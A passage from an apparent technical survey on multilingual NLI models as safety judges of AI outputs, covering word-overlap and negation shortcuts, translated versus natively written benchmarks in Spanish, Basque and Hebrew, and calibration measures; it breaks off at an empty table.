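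Paraphrases cause the opposite error, a wrong "neutral" verdict. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) lowered the word overlap between premise and hypothesis by adding "and true is true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The accuracy of six models fell from 64–74% to 47–58%. In five of the six, wrong "neutral" verdicts rose from roughly a third of all errors to about three quarters or more. A safety judge that depends on shared words will therefore pass violations that use different ones. AI systems seldom state a falsehood in the words the evaluator chose, so missing violations could be the more serious error.

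These probes use only English text pairs, and the word-overlap shortcut may work differently when a Hindi output is compared with an English claim. The two texts share few or no words, though a multilingual model may still match words that are translations of each other. Translation can also reduce word overlap between texts in the same language.

More training data can weaken the shortcut, but sometimes it also makes the model reject valid entailments. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, BERT got almost every HANS pair right and did no worse on MultiNLI. They then left several sentence types out of the added data, including those with clauses after verbs like "said" and "remembered". BERT still learned, with 98% accuracy, that "the tourists said that..." does not entail the clause that follows. But its accuracy on sentences like "the president remembered that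 the actors performed", which does entail that the actors performed, fell from 99% to 43%. A safety judge trained this way might correctly pass text that only quotes a dangerous claim, but miss text that entails one, such as "doctors know that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections".

### Denials, negation words and antonyms

Shared words push a model towards judging that "aspirin is not safe" entails "aspirin is safe", because the first sentence contains every word of the second. McCoy and colleagues found 261 counterexamples to this shortcut in MultiNLI, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". They suggest that a model could account for these by learning to answer "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears, which would be a crude correction.

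This rule gives the right verdict on a simple denial, even though it ignores what the "not" applies to. It would also pass "Don't worry, aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", a clear violation. It wouldn't help with "It is a myth that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", a denial that has no negation word and contains the whole claim. An evaluator who tests a judge only by inserting "not" into the claims would miss both problems.

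A text can also deny a claim by using an antonym, such as "dangerous" instead of "safe". Naik and colleagues tested this by replacing one word of a sentence with its antonym, changing "I love the Cinderella story" to "I hate the Cinderella story", for example. The six models they tested scored between 4% and 36%, and on average about 87% of the errors were "entailment" verdicts. The antonyms that models handled correctly had mostly appeared in contradictions in the training data, so the models had probably memorised particular word pairs. A judge with this weakness would treat a warning that aspirin is dangerous for children with viral infections as a claim that it is safe, and flag it.

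The best-known negation test from this period is harder to interpret. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the hypotheses, again without changing the correct label, and accuracy fell by an average of 23 points. Wrong "neutral" verdicts became more common, whereas a drop caused by the word "not" should have come with more "contradiction" verdicts. Naik and colleagues concluded that the hypotheses' lower word overlap with the premises probably reduced accuracy more than the negation did. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) repeated the tests on newer models and found them still fragile on the negation test. The same models performed well when extra words were added to the premise, which is encouraging for judges that have to read long outputs.

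Training a model on a negation stress test does not mean it has learned to handle negation. Naik and colleagues trained a model on sentence pairs ending in "and false is not true". It scored about 69% on that test, but only 49% when the ending was changed to "and green is not red".

### Hypothesis cues in other languages

Researchers have found similar cues in datasets that people wrote directly in other languages. *IndoNLI* (2021) presents an Indonesian dataset. Lay writers wrote some of its test hypotheses, and experts wrote others. The paper also cites a figure for OCNLI, a Chinese dataset written by native speakers with linguistics training. In *FarsTail* (2020), Amirkhani, AzariJafari and colleagues built a Persian dataset of 10,367 pairs. They tried to limit cues by turning university exam questions into hypotheses and taking the premises from existing web pages.

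| Dataset | Language | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | English | Crowd workers | 67–72% |
| MultiNLI | English | Crowd workers | 52–62% |
| OCNLI | Chinese | Native speakers with training in linguistics | About 66% |
| IndoNLI | Indonesian | Lay writers | About 60% |
| FarsTail | Persian | Exam questions and web sentences | 55% |

Guessing would be right about a third of the time in each case. All of the sets contain cues, but the classifiers differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

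In Indonesian, the cues look much like the English ones. The negation word "tidak" occurs in 2,905 of the lay writers' hypotheses, and 80% of those are contradictions. In MultiNLI, 79% of hypotheses containing "never" are contradictions. Hypothesis-only accuracy was up to 14 points lower on the expert-written pairs, but this may only reflect the experts' different habits, since the classifier was trained only on the lay writers' hypotheses.

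Cues can change with the annotation method, as in the Persian dataset FarsTail. No negation word is among its ten strongest cues, but two words for "only" are, because annotators made false hypotheses by narrowing a general statement, for instance from all the prophets to Jesus alone. Shared words also remained informative. A classifier given only the similarity between the words of the two texts scored 56%. Multilingual BERT, trained on FarsTail, scored 90% on the pairs that this classifier got right and 75% on those it got wrong. When the pairs were instead split by whether a hypothesis-only classifier got them right, the scores were 88% and 78%, so the model probably depended more on overlap than on cues in the hypothesis.

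Natively written training data can therefore still teach shortcuts. A Persian judge trained on FarsTail might lean towards predicting contradiction when a forbidden claim contains "only", while a judge trained on MultiNLI might do the same when it contains "never". If evaluators use different judges in different languages, the claims prone to this error would then differ by language.

### Negation across languages and model sizes

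Languages also differ in how they mark negation. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups seven languages this way for a test of image captions. English, Spanish, Greek and Tagalog use separate particles, Mandarin uses different particles for different functions, and the paper classes Russian and Arabic negation as morphologically complex. Turkish often marks negation inside the verb. For example, "iyileştirir" means "it cures" and "iyileştirmez" means "it does not cure". A model that learned from English to react to a separate word might miss such a suffix. It would then be less likely to report false contradictions but more likely to read a denial as an assertion.

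Early tests in English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese suggested that multilingual models used negation words as a shortcut. Models often got a pair containing such a word right but failed on a matching pair without it, even when the negation did not affect the answer.

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, tested larger models in English, German, Ukrainian and Czech. They took pairs from SNLI and from FEVER, a set of factual claims based on Wikipedia, and dropped the neutral ones. They then negated the main verb of each hypothesis, which was meant to reverse the correct answer, and machine-translated the pairs from English. They prompted nine models with 1.5 to 123 billion parameters to predict whether each hypothesis followed from its premise. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the negated hypotheses, averaged over three small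 and three large models.

| Language | FEVER, up to 7 billion | FEVER, 70 billion or more | SNLI, up to 7 billion | SNLI, 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.2% | 1.8% | 19.7% | 10.1% |
| German | 15.3% | 2.5% | 21.6% | 10.9% |
| Ukrainian | 15.4% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Czech | 15.9% | 2.1% | 23.3% | 13.6% |

Size clearly helps. This contradicts *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), which tested earlier models and found that they mostly scored below simple baselines on negated NLI pairs and that scale helped little. Size is not the only factor, though, since Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy on SNLI than its 12-billion-parameter one.

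The remaining loss on SNLI may partly reflect doubtful labels. One SNLI premise describes two women hiking in the wilderness, and the hypothesis labeled as a contradiction says two women are in the living room. These conflict only if they describe the same scene. The negated hypothesis, "There aren't two women in the living room", therefore doesn't clearly follow from the premise, but the test counts it as entailed. A model would lose points for a reasonable answer on such pairs. FEVER's claims are more specific, so its gap of 2% to 3% is probably a better estimate of how much trouble negation itself still causes large models.

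Results varied less between languages than between models. On SNLI, models did significantly worse in Czech than in the other three languages, but on FEVER they did significantly worse in Czech only when compared with English. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that negative concord may contribute. In Czech, as in Ukrainian, a sentence can contain several negated words that together express a single negation, and a model might count them separately. But models did about as well in Ukrainian as in English, so negative concord can't be the full explanation.

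More recent work suggests that large models represent negation in much the same way across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied six open models in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. It isolated a pattern of internal activity associated with negation in one language and used it to add or remove negation in the others. This also worked in four other languages. The results make it less likely that a large model overlooks a "not" just because it is in Vietnamese, but the task was translation, and a model that represents negation might still fail to use it when judging entailment. McCoy and colleagues made a similar point about BERT, which probably had the grammatical knowledge to tell who saw whom but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it.

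The case for large models doesn't transfer easily to entailment judges, because most of these are much smaller than the smallest model Vrabcová and colleagues tested. Training on NLI may make up for some of that difference, but it is also the source of the shortcuts. Their test also put the negation in the hypothesis, so the results apply most directly to forbidden claims that contain a negation, such as "vaccines do not prevent measles". Denials, which have the negation in the output, need a separate test. A team can write one for its own judge with a few versions of each claim in each language: a denial with a negation word, one with an antonym, a quotation, a paraphrase, and a violation that opens with "don't worry".

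## Experiments comparing translated and natively written data

XNLI, AfriXNLI and most other multilingual NLI test sets are translations from English. But a safety judge usually reads untranslated text, because an AI system that gets a question in Spanish writes its answer in Spanish. To find out whether scores on translated pairs predict accuracy on untranslated text, researchers have written new pairs directly in Spanish, Basque and a few other languages.

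### Translating in the opposite direction

A model may do worse on XNLI's Spanish pairs than on its English ones because of the language or because the Spanish is translated. XNLI can't be used to separate these causes, because only its English pairs are originals. For *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) therefore collected original pairs in Spanish. They took premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper, an economics forum and a celebrity magazine, and had native speakers write one hypothesis per label for each premise. This gave 2,490 pairs, as many as in XNLI's development set. Professional translators then translated the pairs into English, and a machine translation system produced a second English version.

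They also prepared five versions of the MultiNLI training data, each with the same number of examples. One was the original English. Two were English paraphrases made by back-translation, which means machine-translating every sentence into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English. The last two were machine translations into Spanish and Finnish. The table shows the accuracy of XLM-R large after training on each version, averaged over five runs.

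| Training data | XNLI, original English | XNLI, translated into Spanish | New set, original Spanish | New set, professional English translation | New set, machine English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Back-translated via Spanish | 90.3% | 87.1% | 81.4% | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| Back-translated via Finnish | 89.7% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
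| Machine-translated Spanish | 90.2% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.4% | 87.1% | 81.1% | 78.3% | 78.9% |

Translated training data raised accuracy on every translated test, by up to 2 points. On the original Spanish pairs, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. Finnish training data worked almost as well for Spanish as Spanish training data did, even though the usual argument for translate-train is that the model should learn in the language it will read.

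The model trained on original English also did better on the Spanish originals (81.0%) than on professional English translations of the same pairs (77.5%), so accuracy fell 3.5 points when the text was translated into the language the model was trained on. On XNLI, accuracy is 5 points lower on the Spanish translations than on the English originals, a gap most readers would attribute to the change of language. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI overstates how much accuracy XLM-R loses outside English.

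This is encouraging for judges of native text, but only for Spanish, which is close to English and plentiful online. The absolute scores are less encouraging, because the same model scored 85.5% on XNLI's translated Spanish and 81.0% on native Spanish. An evaluator who relied on XNLI would have overestimated the model's accuracy on the native set by 4.5 points. The two sets have different premises and writers, so the new pairs may be harder.

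### Missed entailments

Artetxe and colleagues also counted how often XLM-R predicted each label on XNLI's development set, where each label is correct for a third of the pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Training data | Test languages | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction | Entailments missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
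| Original English | English | 32.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 3% |
| Original English | 14 others | 27.0% | 37.8% | 35.2% | 19% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 14 others | 30.8% | 35.3% | 33.9% | 8% |
| Back-translated via Finnish | 14 others | 33.1% | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1% |

A model that predicts entailment for 27.0% of pairs can't have found more than 27.0 of the 33.3 entailed pairs in every hundred. It missed at least the remaining 6.3:

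share of entailments missed ≥ (33.3 − 27.0) / 33.3 ≈ 19%

The bound assumes every entailment verdict was right. If one in ten was wrong, the model found only 24.3 of the 33.3 and missed 27%. In a safety judge, the missed cases would be violations it let through. The equivalent minimum in English is 3%.

Bad translations can't be the main explanation for these misses. After training on back-translated English, the model predicted entailment for 33.1% of the same pairs, and its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. The model may still have been right about some of the pairs it missed, because a bad translation can break an entailment while the pair keeps its English label.

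Artetxe and colleagues blame the separate translation of XNLI's premises and hypotheses, because a word that appears in both English texts may be translated differently in each. If "safe" appears in both, one Spanish text might use "segura" and the other "inocua". The Spanish pair then shares fewer words than the English pair, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment predicts neutral more often. Training data that went through machine translation has the same mismatches, so a model trained on it learns to rely less on shared words.

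The evidence for this mechanism is indirect but fairly good. In MLQA, a question-answering test, translators saw the relevant sentence while translating each question, which should keep the wording consistent. Translated training data brought no clear gain on MLQA when XLM-R processed the questions in their own language. A later experiment, published by Artetxe and colleagues in 2023, also fits. They adapted a machine translation system to NLI data and used it to translate XNLI's test pairs into English. An English model scored 80.8% when the system translated sentence by sentence and 83.8% when it translated premise and hypothesis together. Joint translation also gives the system more context, so consistent wording may not account for the whole gain.

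### Correcting the balance of labels

An NLI model computes a raw score, or logit, for each of its three labels and converts the logits into probabilities. The 2020 paper corrected the imbalance by adding a constant to each label's logit, adjusting the constants separately for each language until the predicted label shares matched the true ones. Adding b to the entailment logit multiplies the odds of entailment against either other label by e^b. Suppose a model gives 0.40 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. With b = 0.5, the 0.40 becomes 0.66 before rescaling, and the final probabilities are about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.08, which changes the verdict from neutral to entailment.

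This raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4% for the model trained on original English, but added only 0.1 points for the model trained on English back-translated via Finnish. More than half of the gap between the two models therefore came from how readily they predicted each label rather than how well they told the labels apart.

A safety team can't copy the correction as it stands, because it requires the true share of each label. Artetxe and colleagues call tuning it on the test data a form of cheating, and they used separate data for their final results. In deployment, nobody knows beforehand whether violations will make up 1% of outputs or 0.01%. However, a team can get a similar effect by lowering the entailment threshold in the affected language, using a few hundred labelled outputs to set it.

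A translated claim list may recreate XNLI's problem in deployment, though this is an inference because none of these experiments used a claim list. A team might write its forbidden claims in English and send them to translators who don't see the AI system's outputs, just as XNLI's translators didn't see the other half of each pair. If the Spanish outputs call aspirin "segura" and the translated claim calls it "inocua", a judge that relies on shared words may miss the violation in Spanish but catch its English equivalent. The evaluator would then wrongly report that the AI system behaves better in Spanish.

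The effect could be smaller for safety judges than on XNLI, because people who write English claim lists don't see the outputs, whereas the workers who wrote XNLI's English hypotheses were looking at the premise. English judges in deployment therefore already see less overlap between output and claim than there is in XNLI's English pairs. One precaution that takes little effort is to have a native speaker write two or three versions of each claim and to flag an output that entails any of them, though this would cause some extra false alarms.

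### The cost of training on translated text

Training a judge on back-translated data makes it worse at some tasks, even though it appears to reduce missed entailments. Artetxe and colleagues tested the retrained models on Naik and colleagues' English stress tests. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy.

| Stress test | Original English | Back-translated via Finnish | Machine-translated Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
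| Antonyms | 78.4% | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | 56.8% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Low word overlap | 67.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Irrelevant negation | 61.2% | 64.6% | 68.5% |

RoBERTa, the English-only counterpart of XLM-R, showed the same pattern. With back-translation via Finnish, it fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on word overlap.

For a safety judge, the gain on word overlap should mean fewer missed paraphrases. The loss on antonyms suggests more false alarms on correct warnings that aspirin is dangerous, and the loss on numbers matters for claims about doses. Machine translation may cause both losses by failing to preserve exact word choices, so that some training pairs lose the single word that made them contradictions, but the paper doesn't test this.

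Translated training data brought no clear gain on native Spanish, so a team whose judge reads native text could accept these drawbacks for no benefit. The case for translated training data is stronger in translate-test, where the judge reads machine-translated English.

### Machine-translated, corrected and native Basque

Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, made a similar comparison for Basque, which is unrelated to English and has far less text online than Spanish. They machine-translated XNLI into Basque, had professional translators correct the result, and kept both versions. They also built a small native set of 621 pairs. They took 207 premises from Basque news published after the models' pretraining data and asked Basque speakers to write three hypotheses for each, avoiding known cues such as negating a sentence to make a contradiction.

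| Model | Training data | Machine-translated | Corrected | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | English | 75.4% | 81.1% | 73.8% |
| XLM-R large | Machine-translated Basque | 79.9% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on Basque only | Machine-translated Basque | 78.6% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| XLM-R base | English | 69.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | English | 57.9% | 60.1% | 52.4% |
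| Multilingual BERT | Machine-translated Basque | 71.3% | 74.8% | 62.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the native pairs than on either translated version. With 621 pairs, sampling error is plus or minus 3 to 4 points, so the gap between the native pairs and the corrected translation is real, but the smaller gap with the machine translation is less certain for XLM-R large. Heredia and colleagues think the native pairs offer fewer superficial cues. In the translated sets, entailed hypotheses share the most words with their premises, while in the native set contradictions share about as many as entailed hypotheses do. They also think references to Basque culture may make the native pairs harder.

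Performance dropped most on entailment, which is a concern for safety judges. For the best model, XLM-R large trained on machine-translated Basque, F1 on entailment fell from 83.0 on the corrected set to 71.2 on the native one. F1 fell from 87.7 to 80.3 on contradiction and from 80.7 to 73.9 on neutral.

Another result supports the Spanish experiment. Heredia and colleagues trained XLM-R base separately on original English data and on machine translations of it into 14 other languages. On the machine-translated Basque test, 12 of the 14 translated versions beat the original English. On the native Basque test, none of them did, although Spanish came within 0.3 points. Choosing training data by results on the machine-translated test would have meant picking Arabic, which scored 3.4 points lower than English on the native test.

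Prompted models behaved differently. Latxa, a model adapted to Basque, scored 50.9% on the corrected pairs and 53.3% on the native ones. It had no NLI training data from which to learn the cues, so their absence did not lower its score. It still scored about 20 points lower than XLM-R large.

### Translations that change the right answer

The machine-translated Basque set was harder than the corrected one partly because translation errors made some of its labels wrong. For example, "No, I live off campus" became "I don't live off campus", and "I was still scared" became "I am still scared". According to Heredia and colleagues, such errors most often turned an entailment or contradiction into a neutral pair, so a judge that read the Basque correctly would be marked wrong.

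Professional translators made errors of this kind in XNLI too. Conneau and colleagues had checked only French, where relabelling gave almost the same agreement as in English. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) had native speakers relabel 200 pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu. The new labels matched the official ones for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. In one Urdu pair, "a pretty scary day" was translated as a beautiful day, so it no longer contradicted "It was a relaxing day". Agreement was higher for pairs translated by Google Translate, at 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

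Careless or uncertain annotators may account for some of this. Two people labelled every pair independently, and their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 in English but only 0.43 in Hindi and 0.37 in Urdu. Still, the figures make Urdu scores on XNLI hard to interpret. XLM-R large scored 74.0% in Urdu in the same paper, 14 points above the native speakers. Apart from annotator error, a plausible explanation is that part of the score doesn't measure entailment, because the model recovers some official labels from cues that survive translation, such as negation words, even where the Urdu sentences no longer support the label.

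Agrawal and colleagues also estimate how much bad translation inflates the gap between languages. A version of XLM-R large trained on back-translated English scored 14.5 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 13.6 points lower in Urdu. When they machine-translated the English test into each language and back, the gaps shrank to 3.8 and 3.1 points, but this understates the gaps because the model was reading English again. Testing the model on pairs machine-translated into Swahili and Urdu is a fairer comparison, and gave gaps of 10.3 and 6.3 points. Bad translations thus seem to explain about half of the Urdu gap and less than a third of the Swahili one. Even these shares may be too high, since machine translation tends to be more literal than human translation and so is probably easier for the model.

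Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, found much the same with a smaller model. They retranslated the XNLI test sets with Google Translate, and average accuracy for XLM-R base rose from 73.1% to 76.6%. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.7% in Urdu, but only from 76.8% to 78.7% in French. They also inspected the machine-translated training data distributed with XNLI, which a team might use to train a judge with translate-train. The Swahili version of one sentence, about a broken Walkman, consists mostly of repetitions of "sasa" (now) and the English word "up".

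Label damage varies by language, and *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports a milder case for Burmese. Four bilingual annotators relabeled 100 pairs in English and 100 in Burmese. On average, they matched the official label on 71% of the English pairs and somewhat fewer of the Burmese ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of a small amount of label change. Annotators in three projects, including this one, matched 71%, 85% and 90.5% of XNLI's English labels, so a result for another language means little without an English figure from the same team.

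### A native benchmark in Hebrew

The largest and most recent comparison is *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026). It introduces HEntailment, a Hebrew benchmark of 173,460 pairs built from five existing Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarisation and paraphrase. Until then, all Hebrew NLI data was translated, mainly HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI.

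The premises are all original Hebrew text, and each label has its own recipe:

- **Entailment:** the existing annotations supply the hypothesis. A human-written summary, for example, should follow from its article. For the question-answering data, a language model rewrites each question and its answer as a statement.
- **Contradiction:** a rule changes one detail of an entailed hypothesis, such as a name, a number or an adjective. In one pair about Israeli inflation, 1952 became 1949. A second language model discards edits that are ungrammatical or don't contradict the premise.
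- **Neutral:** the hypothesis comes from a different document on a similar topic.

Keinan and Tsarfaty left out contradictions made by negating the verb, because a classifier could spot them without the premise. This kept the cues in the hypotheses fairly weak. On balanced samples, a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 42% on HEntailment and 58% on HebNLI, compared with 33% for guessing.

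The labels are partly automatic. Two native speakers labelled 315 test pairs, matching the official labels on 83% and 89% of them and agreeing with each other on 84.5%. Agreement with the official labels was lowest for contradictions, at 63% for one annotator and 81% for the other. A separate language model confirmed 88% of the labels in the whole test set, and limiting the test to those pairs left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

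Keinan and Tsarfaty then tested transfer in both directions, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Training on native data only sometimes improved performance on translated data. On HebNLI, six generative models gained an average of 0.06 to 0.08 after training on pairs from either question-answering dataset or the paraphrase dataset, but lost an average of 0.11 after training on one of the summary datasets and 0.02 after training on the other. The weakest model gained the most, while the strongest, Gemma 4 31B, lost an average of 0.08.

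In the other direction, they trained models on 15,000 HebNLI pairs and tested them on HEntailment. The native scores below are averages calculated from the paper's results on each of HEntailment's five test sets.

| Model | Type | HebNLI (translated) | HEntailment (native) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R XL | Encoder | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| NeoDictaBERT | Encoder | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Multilingual E5 large | Encoder | 0.78 | 0.37 |
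| AlephBERT | Encoder | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| DictaLM 3.0 1.7B | Generative | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Generative | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Of the models tested, the encoders are the most similar to ordinary entailment judges, and they scored respectably on the translated benchmark but poorly on native text. After this training, the weakest generative models improved on native text by up to 0.19, while the three strongest, Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, lost between 0.26 and 0.29.

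A team that looked only at macro-F1 would greatly overestimate the damage to a safety judge, because most of the loss was on neutral pairs. The three models labelled 2% to 3% of neutral pairs as contradictions before training and 59% to 75% afterwards. An output passes under either label, so these errors would not cause false alarms. The paper doesn't report how many neutral pairs the models labelled as entailment, which would cause false alarms, but the share can't exceed 25% for Gemma 4 12B or 41% for Gemma 4 31B. The three models' accuracy at telling entailment from contradiction, which does affect safety verdicts, fell by 2 to 11 points.

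The shift probably reflects a difference in convention as much as a loss of skill. MultiNLI, like SNLI, treats both sentences as describing the same situation, whereas in HEntailment a statement taken from another document is neutral by construction. Even the model used to check the test set labelled almost half of the neutral pairs from one summary dataset as contradictions. Keinan and Tsarfaty don't test which convention is better.

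The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of translation, whereas the Spanish one did by translating the same pairs. HebNLI and HEntailment also differ in length, subject and construction, and some HEntailment premises are whole articles, too long for XLM-R to process in full. Transfer was also poor between two translated Hebrew benchmarks, HebNLI and LCHAIM, which has long passages. Training on HebNLI raised LCHAIM scores by only 0.07, and training on LCHAIM lowered HebNLI scores by 0.03. Some of the drop on native text would therefore occur with any change of benchmark.

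### Translate-test against zero-shot transfer

Whether to translate outputs into English or judge them directly also depends on whether the test text was natively written or translated. The table compares XLM-R, trained on English and applied to text in the original language, with RoBERTa applied to a machine translation into English. The Spanish row comes from the 2020 experiment and the other two rows from the 2023 paper.

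| Test | Text | Zero-shot transfer | Translate-test | Translate-test, back-translated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Translated | 80.1% | 79.9% | 85.2% |
| New Spanish NLI set | Native | 81.0% | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Product reviews | Native | 60.6% | 57.6% | 58.8% |

Translate-test does clearly better on the translated benchmark once the English model has trained on suitable data, but worse on both native ones. Two native results are limited evidence, especially since rating reviews is a shallow task, the Spanish experiment used an older translation system, and XLM-R handles Spanish well. For a language that the multilingual judge handles badly, translation could easily do better. No one has run that comparison on native NLI pairs. Heredia and colleagues left translate-test out because most of their Basque text had been translated from English.

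Artetxe and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that XNLI might favour translate-test, because text that is already a translation may be easier to translate back. They also note that XNLI's text goes through translation twice, and the resulting loss of shared words puts translate-test at a disadvantage.

The choice of translation system also affects results. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, translate-test averaged 79.9% on XNLI with Google Translate and 78.1% with NLLB, an open system. Zero-shot transfer also averaged 79.9%, but the comparison varied by language. With Google Translate, translate-test scored 2 points higher than zero-shot transfer in Hindi and 3.6 points lower in Turkish.

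Evaluators can also judge each text in both its original language and English translation. In *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, Oh, Ko and Yun (2022) ran multilingual BERT on both versions and averaged the probabilities. On a paraphrase test, each version alone scored 88.1% and the average scored 89.1%. On product reviews, the two versions scored 55.1% and 54.5%, and the average scored 56.1%. The gains are small and each text must be judged twice, but outputs on which the two verdicts disagree are good candidates for human review by a safety team.

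### How far a translated benchmark can vouch for a judge

In Basque, the translated benchmark was a good guide to which model was better when the models had the same kind of training. Heredia and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on English and five trained on machine-translated Basque. Within each group, the corrected translation and the native set ranked the classifiers in the same order. The two sets sometimes disagreed when comparing classifiers from different groups. For example, multilingual BERT trained on translated Basque beat XLM-R base trained on English by 1.4 points on the corrected set but lost to it by 2.5 points on the native set. All nine classifiers scored 7 to 12 points higher on the corrected set than on the native set.

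In Hebrew, even the ranking of models changed between translated and native text. AlephBERT had the lowest translated score of the four encoders in the table but beat two of them on native text, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters matched one with 31 billion.

A very low score on well-translated pairs is thus a good reason to reject a judge, but a high score isn't enough to trust one with native text. XLM-R large's 81% on corrected Basque is better read as an upper limit on its accuracy with native text than as an estimate of it. A judge that scores lower on XNLI in another language than in English isn't necessarily weak in that language, because the Spanish result shows that translation alone can produce such a gap.

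The alternative is to write test pairs in the language itself, which is slow but feasible even for languages with little written text. Armstrong, Hewitt and Manning (2022) did this in *JamPatoisNLI* for Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole with no standard spelling. They took 650 premises, almost all from Twitter, and Armstrong, a native speaker, wrote a hypothesis for each. Two other speakers labelled 100 pairs, and both confirmed the intended label on 89, including all 34 entailments. A safety team could do the same with real outputs as premises and its own claims as hypotheses, but it would need more violations than the 67 entailed pairs in this test set. With 67, a measured sensitivity of 75% could be off by about 10 points in either direction. Reducing that to 4 points takes around 400 violations per language.

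## Measurements of confidence across languages

A confidence threshold chosen on English outputs works as intended in Urdu only if the judge's confidence is equally reliable in both languages. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, in each language.

### Expected calibration error

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators record the probability of the label the model chose for each test pair and sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen. In each bin they compare average confidence with accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

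ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

The sum runs over the bins. Of the n predictions, n_b fall in bin b, where acc_b is the accuracy and conf_b is the average confidence. The table shows the calculation for twenty invented predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
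| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two. These errors add up because ECE uses the absolute gap in each bin. Average confidence (0.775) exceeds overall accuracy (0.70) by only 7.5 points because the errors partly cancel in that comparison.

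### Multilingual encoders in 2022

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, trained XLM-R large and multilingual BERT (mBERT) on English examples and measured their ECE in other languages. On XNLI, XLM-R's ECE was 7.3 points in English, 13.3 on average in the other 14 languages and 19.1 in Swahili, the worst. mBERT's ECE was 5.4 in English, 12.3 on average in the other languages and 45.2 in Thai. Its average outside English would be about 9.8 without Thai.

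These models were trained on only 40,000 pairs, about a tenth of MultiNLI. Training on the full dataset lowered the errors, but the models were still worse calibrated outside English, particularly in Swahili, Thai and Urdu.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for properties of a language that predict its calibration error. For XLM-R on XNLI, ECE correlated at −0.80 with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in the language, −0.88 with the language's syntactic similarity to English, and −0.85 with the proportion of subwords (the word fragments a model reads) it shares with English. For mBERT, the correlations were only about −0.4, but excluding Thai strengthened them to between −0.78 and −0.88.

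With so few languages, the correlations can't show which of the three properties matters, because a language like German scores high on all of them and Swahili scores low. Models also tend to be less accurate in the languages where they are badly calibrated, so part of the pattern may come from models that lose accuracy without becoming less confident. *C3* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported this kind of overconfidence in multilingual models and found that it seemed to grow with a language's distance from English.

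### Three ways to correct the confidence

Temperature scaling works on a finished model. It divides the model's logits by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels in a development set most probable, which takes little data because T is the only number to fit.

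Label smoothing changes the training target. Normally the target gives the correct label a probability of 1. With smoothing, it might give that label 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05, so training no longer pushes the model's confidence towards 100%.

In few-shot tuning, developers continue training the model on examples in the target language. Ahuja and colleagues used up to 2,500 examples per language. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on XNLI for languages other than English, in points.

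| Method | Needs labelled data in the language | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, worst language | mBERT, average | mBERT, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
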